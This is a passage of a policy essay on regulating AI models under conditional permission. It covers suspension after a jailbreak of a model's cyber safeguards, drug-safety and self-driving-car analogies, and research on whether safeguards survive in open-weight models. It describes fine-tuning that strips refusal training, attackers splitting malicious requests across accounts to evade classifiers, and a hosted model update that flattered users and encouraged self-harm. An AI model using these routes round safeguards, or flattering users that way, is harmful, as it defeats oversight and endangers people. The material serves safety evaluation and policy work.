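A regulator would need staff to test safeguards. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would need $84 million a year. Without enough testers, a regulator would have to choose between trusting the developer and suspending the model until someone could examine it.

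### Suspending one function instead of the model

The June order divided users by nationality, which had little to do with the bypass, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. The order also took Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software, although the bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

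Rozenshtein pointed out that controls based on nationality could also keep some of Anthropic's own researchers away from the model while the company needed them to repair it. The department exempted those employees only after two weeks.

A regulator could instead have ordered Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests there, so Anthropic might have been able to do this within hours. People using Fable 5 for translation or accounting could have kept using it. The main difficulty is that this relies on a classifier to recognise cybersecurity requests, and somebody had just fooled one. Anthropic could have made the classifier much stricter for a few days, which would have blocked many ordinary programming requests, but far fewer requests than a complete shutdown.

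The Grok blocks were also broader than the problem, since the complaints concerned images and the blocks covered the whole chatbot. A government that blocks a service from outside can't easily block just one function. To do that, it has to order the company to disable the function and then check that the company has done so. A complete block makes more sense if the company won't cooperate or the dangerous function can't be isolated.

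### What restores access, and who can overrule the regulator

When the regulator imposes a suspension, it should say what would end it. For a failure like the one in June, it could require someone other than the developer to repeat the reported technique, try variations on it and make unscripted attacks on the new safeguard. The tester should also measure how many more harmless requests the repair blocks, so that it doesn't leave legitimate users worse off.

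Promises about future conduct are useful for keeping permission but poor evidence that a safeguard works. Commitments like Anthropic's could accompany a test. If the regulator needs to restore access before testing is complete, it can do so for vetted users first, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5.

An appeal is of little use unless it is fast. The order allowed Anthropic to apply for export licences, but that was hardly a practical way to serve hundreds of millions of people. The damage also accrued faster than a lawsuit could proceed. Rasser reports that Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable, and the suspension ended a week after Legion sued. Even under the July FRONTIER text, which would replace such orders with a statutory procedure, an 18-day suspension could end before any court could review it.

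Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout. This protects developers from an official with a grudge, but it fits poorly with conditional permission, which puts that burden on the developer. As a compromise, the government could act for a few days on credible evidence of a serious failure, but would then have to show an independent reviewer that the failure was real and serious enough to count. If it did, the developer would have to prove that it had fixed the failure before full service returned. Customers should be able to submit evidence too, because they may lose as much as the developer.

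### Whether suspension discourages people from reporting flaws

Amazon tested Claude Fable 5, found a weakness and told Anthropic, which is what safety researchers generally want companies to do. After Amazon's chief executive also told the government, Amazon's customers lost access to the model, and Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions, went into a crisis. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic. Others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

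The jokes are weak evidence that anyone will stay quiet next time. In response to the episode, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so at least one reporting channel has grown. But people still have an incentive to hide flaws, particularly the developer, which usually knows most about its model's weaknesses and loses most from a suspension.

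Suppose a suspension costs a developer $180 million, and a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of being discovered. If reporting a flaw always leads to a suspension, reporting it costs $180 million, while hiding it costs an average of $18 million if the only penalty is the same suspension later. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make reporting cheaper. If a promptly reported flaw instead led to a brief restriction on one function, costing $2 million, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

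A developer can also avoid learning about flaws. It might hire fewer red teamers, give them less time, or define a jailbreak so narrowly that few findings qualify. A regulator can partly prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of outside testing and by treating a steady flow of minor reports as a sign that the testing works.

Rivals have the opposite incentive. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that the government could shut down a model whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and, as Rasser describes it, a competitor. There is no good evidence that Amazon reported the flaw to hurt Anthropic, and Jassy's warning about other companies' models suggests otherwise. Still, a company might be tempted to exaggerate a flaw if it knew that one phone call could take a competitor's product off the market. Requiring independent reproduction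 of the flaw before a suspension, except in emergencies too urgent to wait, would remove most of that temptation.

Independent researchers need the same legal protection as a regulator's own testers, since they may otherwise fear losing their accounts or getting sued. A law could limit this protection to those who test in good faith, report privately and don't publish a working method before the developer has had time to repair the flaw. It could also guarantee that developers are never fined just for promptly reporting a flaw. The regulator would still need the power to suspend the model if the reported flaw was dangerous enough, so developers would still have some reason not to report. They would have less reason if they knew beforehand which flaws could lead to suspension.

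## Medicines and self-driving cars allowed under continuing conditions

Anthropic regained permission to sell Fable 5 by adding a classifier and making promises. It is too early to know how well this arrangement will work over several years. US drug regulators have run similar arrangements since 2008, and California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014. In some of these cases, a safeguard met its target while people came to harm in ways the target didn't cover.

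### Selling a dangerous drug with safeguards attached

Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects, but it also treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows its sale under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety plan that the manufacturer has to write, carry out and assess. Among other things, a patient who could become pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy can dispense the drug.

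The strictest plans contain "elements to assure safe use", according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013). The FDA can require special training for prescribers and certification for pharmacies, limit a drug to hospitals, or require a laboratory result before each prescription. It may impose these elements only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval, so the drug's approval depends on them. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that by May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS, and 59 included such elements.

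The law also protects patients from excessive safeguards. Each safeguard must address a specific serious risk and must not unduly restrict access to the drug. An AI law could include a similar rule. A biologist or security researcher would then have grounds to challenge a classifier that blocked their work without good reason.

The manufacturer normally has to assess the programme within 18 months, three years and seven years of its approval. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA often wants an assessment every six months or every year. An assessment plan lists the data to collect, such as the number of patients on a register or the results of a survey on whether doctors understand the risks. FDA staff then judge whether the programme is meeting its goals. After three years, the FDA can end the assessments if it finds that the manufacturer is managing the risks adequately.

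### Few programmes could show that they worked

The Inspector General reviewed the latest assessments of 49 programmes and the FDA's verdict on each.

| Main component of the programme | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Plan for informing health workers | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Printed guide for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
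| Total | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

Only one of the 19 programmes for the riskiest drugs was meeting all its goals, but the other 18 drugs weren't necessarily harming people. Programmes usually failed because patients or prescribers didn't know enough about the risks, and they may have used the drugs safely anyway. Some programmes were also assessed too early to judge. More seriously, for 21 of the 49 programmes the FDA either couldn't tell or didn't record whether the safeguards were working, and the drugs stayed on sale.

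Part of the problem was that the FDA could fine a manufacturer for breaking the terms of its REMS but had no legal power to penalise one for leaving out data that the assessment plan requested. Almost half of the assessments lacked some of this data. Ten assessments arrived late, which the FDA could have penalised but didn't. Of 22 deficiencies that FDA reviewers had found in earlier assessments, 19 were still there in the next.

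An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If permission continues when the evidence is missing, the developer no longer has to prove anything after release. A better rule would legally require developers to supply the data and automatically narrow their permission, perhaps to vetted users, if they didn't. The Inspector General went further and recommended that the FDA consider removing a drug if its programme kept failing after several changes. Removal is hard when patients depend on the drug, and it would also be hard with an AI model that thousands of businesses had built into their products.

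### Fentanyl reached the wrong patients

The FDA's fentanyl programme shows the risk of measuring the wrong thing. Some fentanyl products dissolve in the mouth and act within minutes. The FDA approved them only for sudden cancer pain in patients already tolerant to opioids, because a dose can stop breathing in anyone else. From 2012, prescribers, pharmacists and patients had to certify that they understood this.

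Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, studied nearly 5,000 pages of FDA documents on the programme. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that at least 65% of people surveyed should answer each key knowledge question correctly, but the FDA had set no numerical target for reducing harm. After five years, 92% of prescribers knew that the products were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance. Yet insurance claims suggested that between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients, depending on the product, lacked this tolerance.

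The surveys were weak evidence even about knowledge. Each year the manufacturers stopped collecting responses at about 300, when fewer than 6% of the prescribers contacted had answered, and nobody checked whether those who answered were typical. The insurance figures are also uncertain, because claims can miss opioids that a patient got in hospital or paid for in cash. The FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. Still, only an enormous error in these figures would mean there was no problem.

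The manufacturers were also responsible for catching doctors who broke the rules. They relied largely on reports to their call centre and similar sources, and from the second year onwards reported no cases of prescribing to patients without tolerance. In the fourth year, insurance data they had commissioned indicated that 12,916 patients without tolerance had received prescriptions. They never reported removing a prescriber for this. An AI developer that finds no misuse in its logs may likewise have poor monitoring, so a regulator should ask how many planted test cases the monitoring caught.

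One change weakened the safeguard. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After complaints from manufacturers and some doctors, the FDA let doctors state only that they understood what tolerance meant. The agency did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was failing to meet its overall goal.

The programme did some good, though. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined claims from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Prescriptions dropped in the first year but had nearly recovered by the end of 2014, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*. However, prescriptions for patients without previous tolerance fell and stayed lower, according to Hackensack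 Meridian Health's *Fentanyl Scripts After FDA REMS Program* (2019). The two studies are compatible, because a programme can reduce dangerous prescribing and still leave far too much of it.

### Clozapine and the end of a condition

Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy white blood cells and leave a patient open to fatal infections. Under its REMS, prescribers had to report a patient's blood count before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025).

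The programme ended on 13 June 2025, although the danger remained. FDA (2025) explained that doctors understood the risk much better than when clozapine was first approved in 1989, and that the drug's warnings and prescribing instructions were now enough. The agency had reviewed studies covering 20 years of data and had heard from patients and caregivers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a missing result no longer stops a pharmacy from dispensing clozapine.

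OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that in November the FDA ordered the manufacturers of thalidomide and two related drugs to allow home pregnancy tests in some cases and drop certain patient surveys. The FDA kept the most important check, a negative pregnancy test before dispensing. This is a sensible way to loosen a condition, because the test can prevent the injury, while a survey only records what a patient knows.

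Loosening conditions can also help competition. Generic drug companies have complained that brand-name manufacturers used these programmes to delay rivals, according to AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl*. A large AI developer could also delay rivals if a law required a safeguard that only it could supply.

These programmes are a good template for vetted access to a hosted model such as Mythos 5, because the developer can refuse service as a pharmacist can withhold a drug. They fit poorly once someone has copied the weights, because each new copy costs almost nothing, whereas every dose of a drug has to come from a factory. Most patients also want the safeguard to work, since they would be the ones harmed. No test can establish what a stranger will do with an AI model in the way a blood test can establish that clozapine is safe for a patient today. A first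 assessment after 18 months would also be much too late for AI, where safeguards can change greatly in six months.

### Opioids that are hard to crush

Abuse-deterrent opioids are closer to AI safeguards because some people deliberately try to defeat the protections manufacturers build in. A long-acting painkiller holds many hours' worth of drug in one tablet. Some people crush the tablet to release the drug all at once, then snort or inject it. Manufacturers responded with tablets that resist crushing or turn to gel in water.

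In guidance called *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the FDA set out four categories of evidence for such products. Each has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

| Category | What the manufacturer studies | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Whether people can crush, grind or dissolve the product and extract the drug | Whether a red team can find a jailbreak |
| 2. Pharmacokinetic | How quickly the drug enters the blood after tampering | How much of the model's skill survives the jailbreak |
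| 3. Clinical | How much experienced recreational users like the tampered product | How much the answers help a realistic attacker |
| 4. After sale | Whether abuse, overdoses and deaths fall in the community | Whether real misuse and harm fall |

The first three categories of evidence are used to predict whether a product will deter abuse, and the fourth is used to check that prediction. Most published AI safeguard results belong in the first category, with some in the second and third. When the FDA's advisers reviewed reformulated OxyContin in 2020, the agency had not yet approved a label claim based on the fourth category for any opioid.

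The FDA's guidance on abuse-deterrent opioids concerned what manufacturers could claim on labels. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Approach to Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* points out that it did not make abuse deterrence a condition of approval. The guidance also recommended comparing new products directly with those already on sale, which Pink Sheet's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Could Gain Significant First-Mover Advantage Under FDA Guidance* called an unusual policy for the agency. The comparison puts some pressure on manufacturers to match the best current practice.

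### What happened when OxyContin changed

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush or inject. The new tablet reduced abuse of OxyContin itself. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) reports a survey of more than 2,500 people with opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug of abuse fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years later.

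Many had moved to other drugs. Among a smaller group who had abused both versions, 24% had found a way around the new tablet's protections against abuse and 66% had switched to another opioid, most commonly heroin. Heroin is often more dangerous than a tablet because the buyer doesn't know the dose.

Such a survey can't establish that the new tablet increased deaths, since heroin use might have risen anyway. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested this by comparing states. Every state got the new tablet at the same time, but OxyContin misuse had been much more common in some than in others. If the new tablet pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. They did, starting soon after the change. The paper attributes a substantial share of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the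 new tablet.

The heroin supply and police action against clinics that sold prescriptions also changed in those years, but they could explain the result only if they hit the same states at the same time. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019), which used different methods, makes that less likely. It found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the new tablet appeared, and estimated that each opioid death the tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

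In a 2021 follow-up study, Powell and Pacula examined whether the new tablet had helped in the long run by leading fewer people to start abusing opioids. They found that the more exposed states later had faster growth in overdose deaths, largely from illegal fentanyl.

### Opana ER and a more dangerous route

With another painkiller, Opana ER, people kept abusing the drug but in a more dangerous way. Its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a crush-resistant version in 2012 that was harder to snort, and more people began injecting it. *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana* (Peters, Pontones and colleagues, 2016) described an outbreak in which 181 people were diagnosed with HIV. About 88% of them said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone, the drug in Opana ER.

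In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the product, citing the shift from snorting to injection. It was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed the following month.

Four years earlier, in May 2013, the FDA had refused to let Endo advertise the new version as abuse-deterrent, partly because people could readily prepare it for injection and some data suggested that a growing share of abuse involved needles. But Endo could still sell the tablets without that claim. If permission to sell them had depended on the safeguard working, the FDA could have acted in 2013, though on inconclusive evidence.

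### Whether AI misuse would move in the same way

An AI safeguard can also pass its test while attackers switch to another model. Suppose it stops 90 of 100 attackers from getting help from one model, but 70 of those 90 then get equally good help from another. The developer would correctly report a 90% reduction in successful misuse of its own model, but the number of attackers who get help from any model would fall by only 20%.

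Displacement would probably do less harm in AI than it did with OxyContin, at least for the most capable models. Heroin was stronger than the tablet it replaced, whereas an attacker shut out of the best model usually has to use a worse one. People with an addiction also have a strong reason to keep looking for a substitute, while some would-be attackers will give up, as Clymer and colleagues' method requires. But other models can catch up within months, after which the safeguard protects the public much less.

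Some attackers would stay with the same model and change their method, as Opana ER users did with the drug. If a classifier blocks obvious requests for malware, they may split the work into innocent-looking pieces across many accounts, which is harder for the developer to notice. Testers should therefore examine what attackers would do next as well as whether they got through. The capability should still be protected, but a regulator would do better to estimate the displacement beforehand and put pressure on the substitutes at the same time.

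Economists could detect the shift to heroin because officials count overdose deaths by drug and state. But nobody keeps a comparable record of crimes by AI model, so the same kind of failure could go unnoticed for much longer.

### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies put self-driving cars on the road in three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and finally deploys the cars to the public. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

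At each stage the company must specify where and when its cars can drive themselves, for example on city streets below a certain speed and not in heavy fog. It needs new approval before it extends a deployment to faster roads or new areas. It must also report collisions, and the DMV can suspend or revoke a permit if it finds the cars unsafe. California sets strong conditions on where the cars may drive, but it relies heavily on the company for evidence of safety, because the company does the testing itself and certifies that the cars are safe to deploy.

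Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all the stages by 2023. That August the state let it run paid driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

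The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended at the first stop to officials, who learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to show all of it but had connection problems at some meetings, and that they failed to point out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

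One crash reveals little about how often a fleet will injure people, but it can expose a specific fault. Cruise had to recall the software in 950 cars to fix the fault exposed by this crash. The misrepresentation was a more general reason for suspension, because a regulator that relies on a company's own evidence has to be able to trust that evidence. An AI law should treat concealment as a separate ground for suspension.

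The suspension was also better designed than the order against Fable 5. The DMV acted under published rules, gave its reasons and told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could keep testing with safety drivers, so it could have developed and checked a fix. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

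### What California changed afterwards

The Cruise case showed that the DMV lacked powers between asking a company to make changes voluntarily and taking its cars off the road. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would give it such powers, such as limiting a company's fleet size, speeds or operating area. The proposal also required 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. That is enough to catch clumsy driving, but far less than the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that a car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone.

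A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so a state law in effect since July 2026 lets police give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. An AI regulator could use similar notices to build a record of small failures before a large one occurs.

Deployment has since produced much better evidence than testing could. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), many of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving and found that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much California's permits contributed, since Waymo drove many of those miles in Arizona, where the rules are much lighter.

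AI models and self-driving cars both change through software updates, and a new version can behave differently from the one the regulator approved. California mainly requires new approval when a company wants its cars to drive in different conditions. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer make small fixes without retesting, but require new tests before the developer gives a model new tools or opens it to a new group of users.

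Staged deployment is less reassuring for AI than for self-driving cars, because road hazards stay roughly predictable, while a single universal jailbreak can suddenly defeat safeguards that had worked well until then. Self-driving cars do have some adversaries. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, but they had to walk up to each car, and the car stopped safely.

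### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already use a similar standard to decide whether someone has driven carelessly, so the phrase is less vague than it looks. The government still has to turn the wording into tests, and in 2025 it expected the full system to be running in the second half of 2027.

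The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold information it should have disclosed, which is roughly what Cruise did.

A regulator could try a similar standard for AI, requiring that a model give a stranger no more dangerous help than a careful and competent expert would. This would be useful for judging single answers, and it would also catch overblocking, since a good chemist is willing to discuss bleach. It works less well for a whole deployment. A chemist talks to a few people and would become suspicious of someone who came back a thousand times with slightly different questions. A model may answer millions of people a day, so even if it were as careful as the chemist in each conversation, it would give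 dangerous help far more often.

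## Whether safeguards survive in open-weight models

Cruise's driverless cars came off the road when California suspended the company's permits, but if a regulator withdrew permission for an open-weight model, every copy people had already downloaded would keep working.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that August and later downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

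### What comes with the file

Most of the safeguards in a hosted service run on the developer's computers, outside the model itself.

| Safeguard | What happens after someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | The developer can publish them too, but the user can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | The user no longer needs an account |
| Monitoring | The developer sees no requests or answers |
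| Refusal training | It comes with the weights, but further training can weaken it |
| Missing knowledge | The model still lacks it until someone supplies it |
| Repairs | The developer can publish a new version, but the old copies remain |

Refusal training is the weakest of the safeguards included in a model's weights. People have altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove it, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary work. With enough data and training, someone can undo the safeguards in any open-weight model, so a defence can only increase the amount of data and training required.

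*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights is misdirected, because customers can fine-tune some hosted models too. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. This is a good reason to include fine-tuning services in any safeguard test. But the developer of a hosted model can inspect customers' training data, run classifiers on the altered model and close the service if these measures fail.

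The capability gap between open and closed models is also small. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might relate to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Another version used a classifier to restore harmless documents late in training. The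 filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing. They did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Safeguards added after the original training had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge.

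However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little if an attacker can find the passage by searching and read it directly. This is reassuring for a single fact but less so for a long project, where a capable model could explain and combine dozens of papers that a novice would struggle to follow. Human experts search their own subject better than non-experts do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

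Partial filtering of training data did little in a larger model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Halving the data on a subject is much weaker than removing it, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They suggest that a regulator should test what a model knows instead of accepting a developer's statement that it filtered the data.

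Filtering seems to work better for broad areas of science than for narrow topics or general behaviour such as producing abusive text. It may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

This approach can also fail legitimate users, as a false positive does. A biologist who downloads a filtered model gets one that lacks some knowledge of biology, and the developer can't restore that knowledge for trusted users without creating another file that could leak. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a possible solution, which is to concentrate knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in separate modules during training. In principle, a developer could publish the model without the virology module and offer the complete version to vetted biologists as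 a hosted service. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, so the method still has to be shown to work on much larger ones.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that exposes a model to simulated tampering during training. The paper described TAR as the first method to withstand the researchers' rigorous red teaming, and concluded that progress on the problem was feasible.

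Later tests were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons, partly because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field, where inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but even the best defences last only several hundred when other people attack them.

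In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* still called TAR promising but early-stage. The same month, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues reported in *TamperBench* that they had attacked 21 open models, including one hardened with TAR and four hardened in other ways. They used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. They graded how fully and convincingly each altered model complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and all 21 scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack.

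These scores measure willingness to help, so a high score doesn't mean a model can give expert advice on weapons. The study also focused on refusals and did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material. It is still strong evidence that a regulator should give refusal training almost no credit when a developer wants to publish the weights.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, has similar problems. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering deserves more credit, provided the model is also tested with access to relevant documents.

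### Testing the model at its worst

A regulator could ignore the safeguards and measure how dangerous the model becomes after someone has tried hard to make it dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a worst-case assessment of an open model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, much as the FDA's guidance on crush-resistant opioids considers tampering.

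OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed that attackers would have strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own training tools to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

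They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level of danger in its *Preparedness Framework*, so an altered model weaker than o3 would presumably be below that level too.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests an existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

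The version trained for hacking improved little. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals made no difference, and specialist training only slightly improved results on the professional-level ones. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but would not significantly advance it.

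The researchers acknowledged that they did not fine-tune the rival open models as they had gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could already become. This probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Other limitations could have made it look safer than it was. For example, the training dataset was fairly small, and the researchers did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

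### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the method, and that OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers were not online. It rejected a suggestion to apply one performance-boosting technique to every test because it expected little further gain. SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the altered model generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable than o3.

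METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. Its review was narrow, because OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the model should be released. OpenAI carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations but only partly addressed the other, which was to explain clearly what would make a model "High" risk. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI had trained the model but not what thresholds it had used. Under a conditional permission, the regulator would publish the thresholds in advance.

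METR also noted that the review did not cover actors with larger budgets than OpenAI had assumed. Its example was a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the altered model. This possibility affects how large a budget the test should assume, though who would be legally responsible for the altered model is a separate question.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

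### A condition based on a budget

A law could require developers to pass a test like OpenAI's experiment before publishing a model's weights. The regulator would specify the attacker's computing budget, data, skill and time, and set a capability that the altered model must not reach. For instance, it might allow five experienced engineers $1 million of computing, three months, all public data and a web search tool. The developer could publish the weights only if the team failed to produce a model that matched experts at debugging dangerous laboratory work.

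Whether safeguards survive depends heavily on the attack budget. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100, plus the cost of obtaining the text. A filtered model could pass a test with a $100 budget, but a $1 million budget would pay for 10,000 times as much computing. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of tampering may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle collecting the data is.

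Attackers may be limited more by skill than by money. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $6.3 million at the same assumed price. An attacker with a few million dollars could come close to paying for the final training run of a similar model, though not for the staff, data and failed experiments behind it. A regulator that specified only an attacker's budget would leave out much of what makes the attacker dangerous.

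The regulator should also base the budget on the best-equipped people who might plausibly publish an altered version of the model, including people who mean no harm, rather than on a typical criminal. Once one skilled group has altered a model and published the result, a novice can download it for free.

Costs also fall over time. Suppose it costs *K* to push a model past the capability limit on the day of release, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. Someone with *A* to spend will be able to afford it after this many years:

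log(*K* / *A*) / log *g*

The table assumes that somebody is willing to spend $100,000.

| Cost on the day of release | Years until affordable if the cost halves each year | If it falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.3 | 1 |
| $10 million | 6.6 | 2 |
| $100 million | 10 | 3 |

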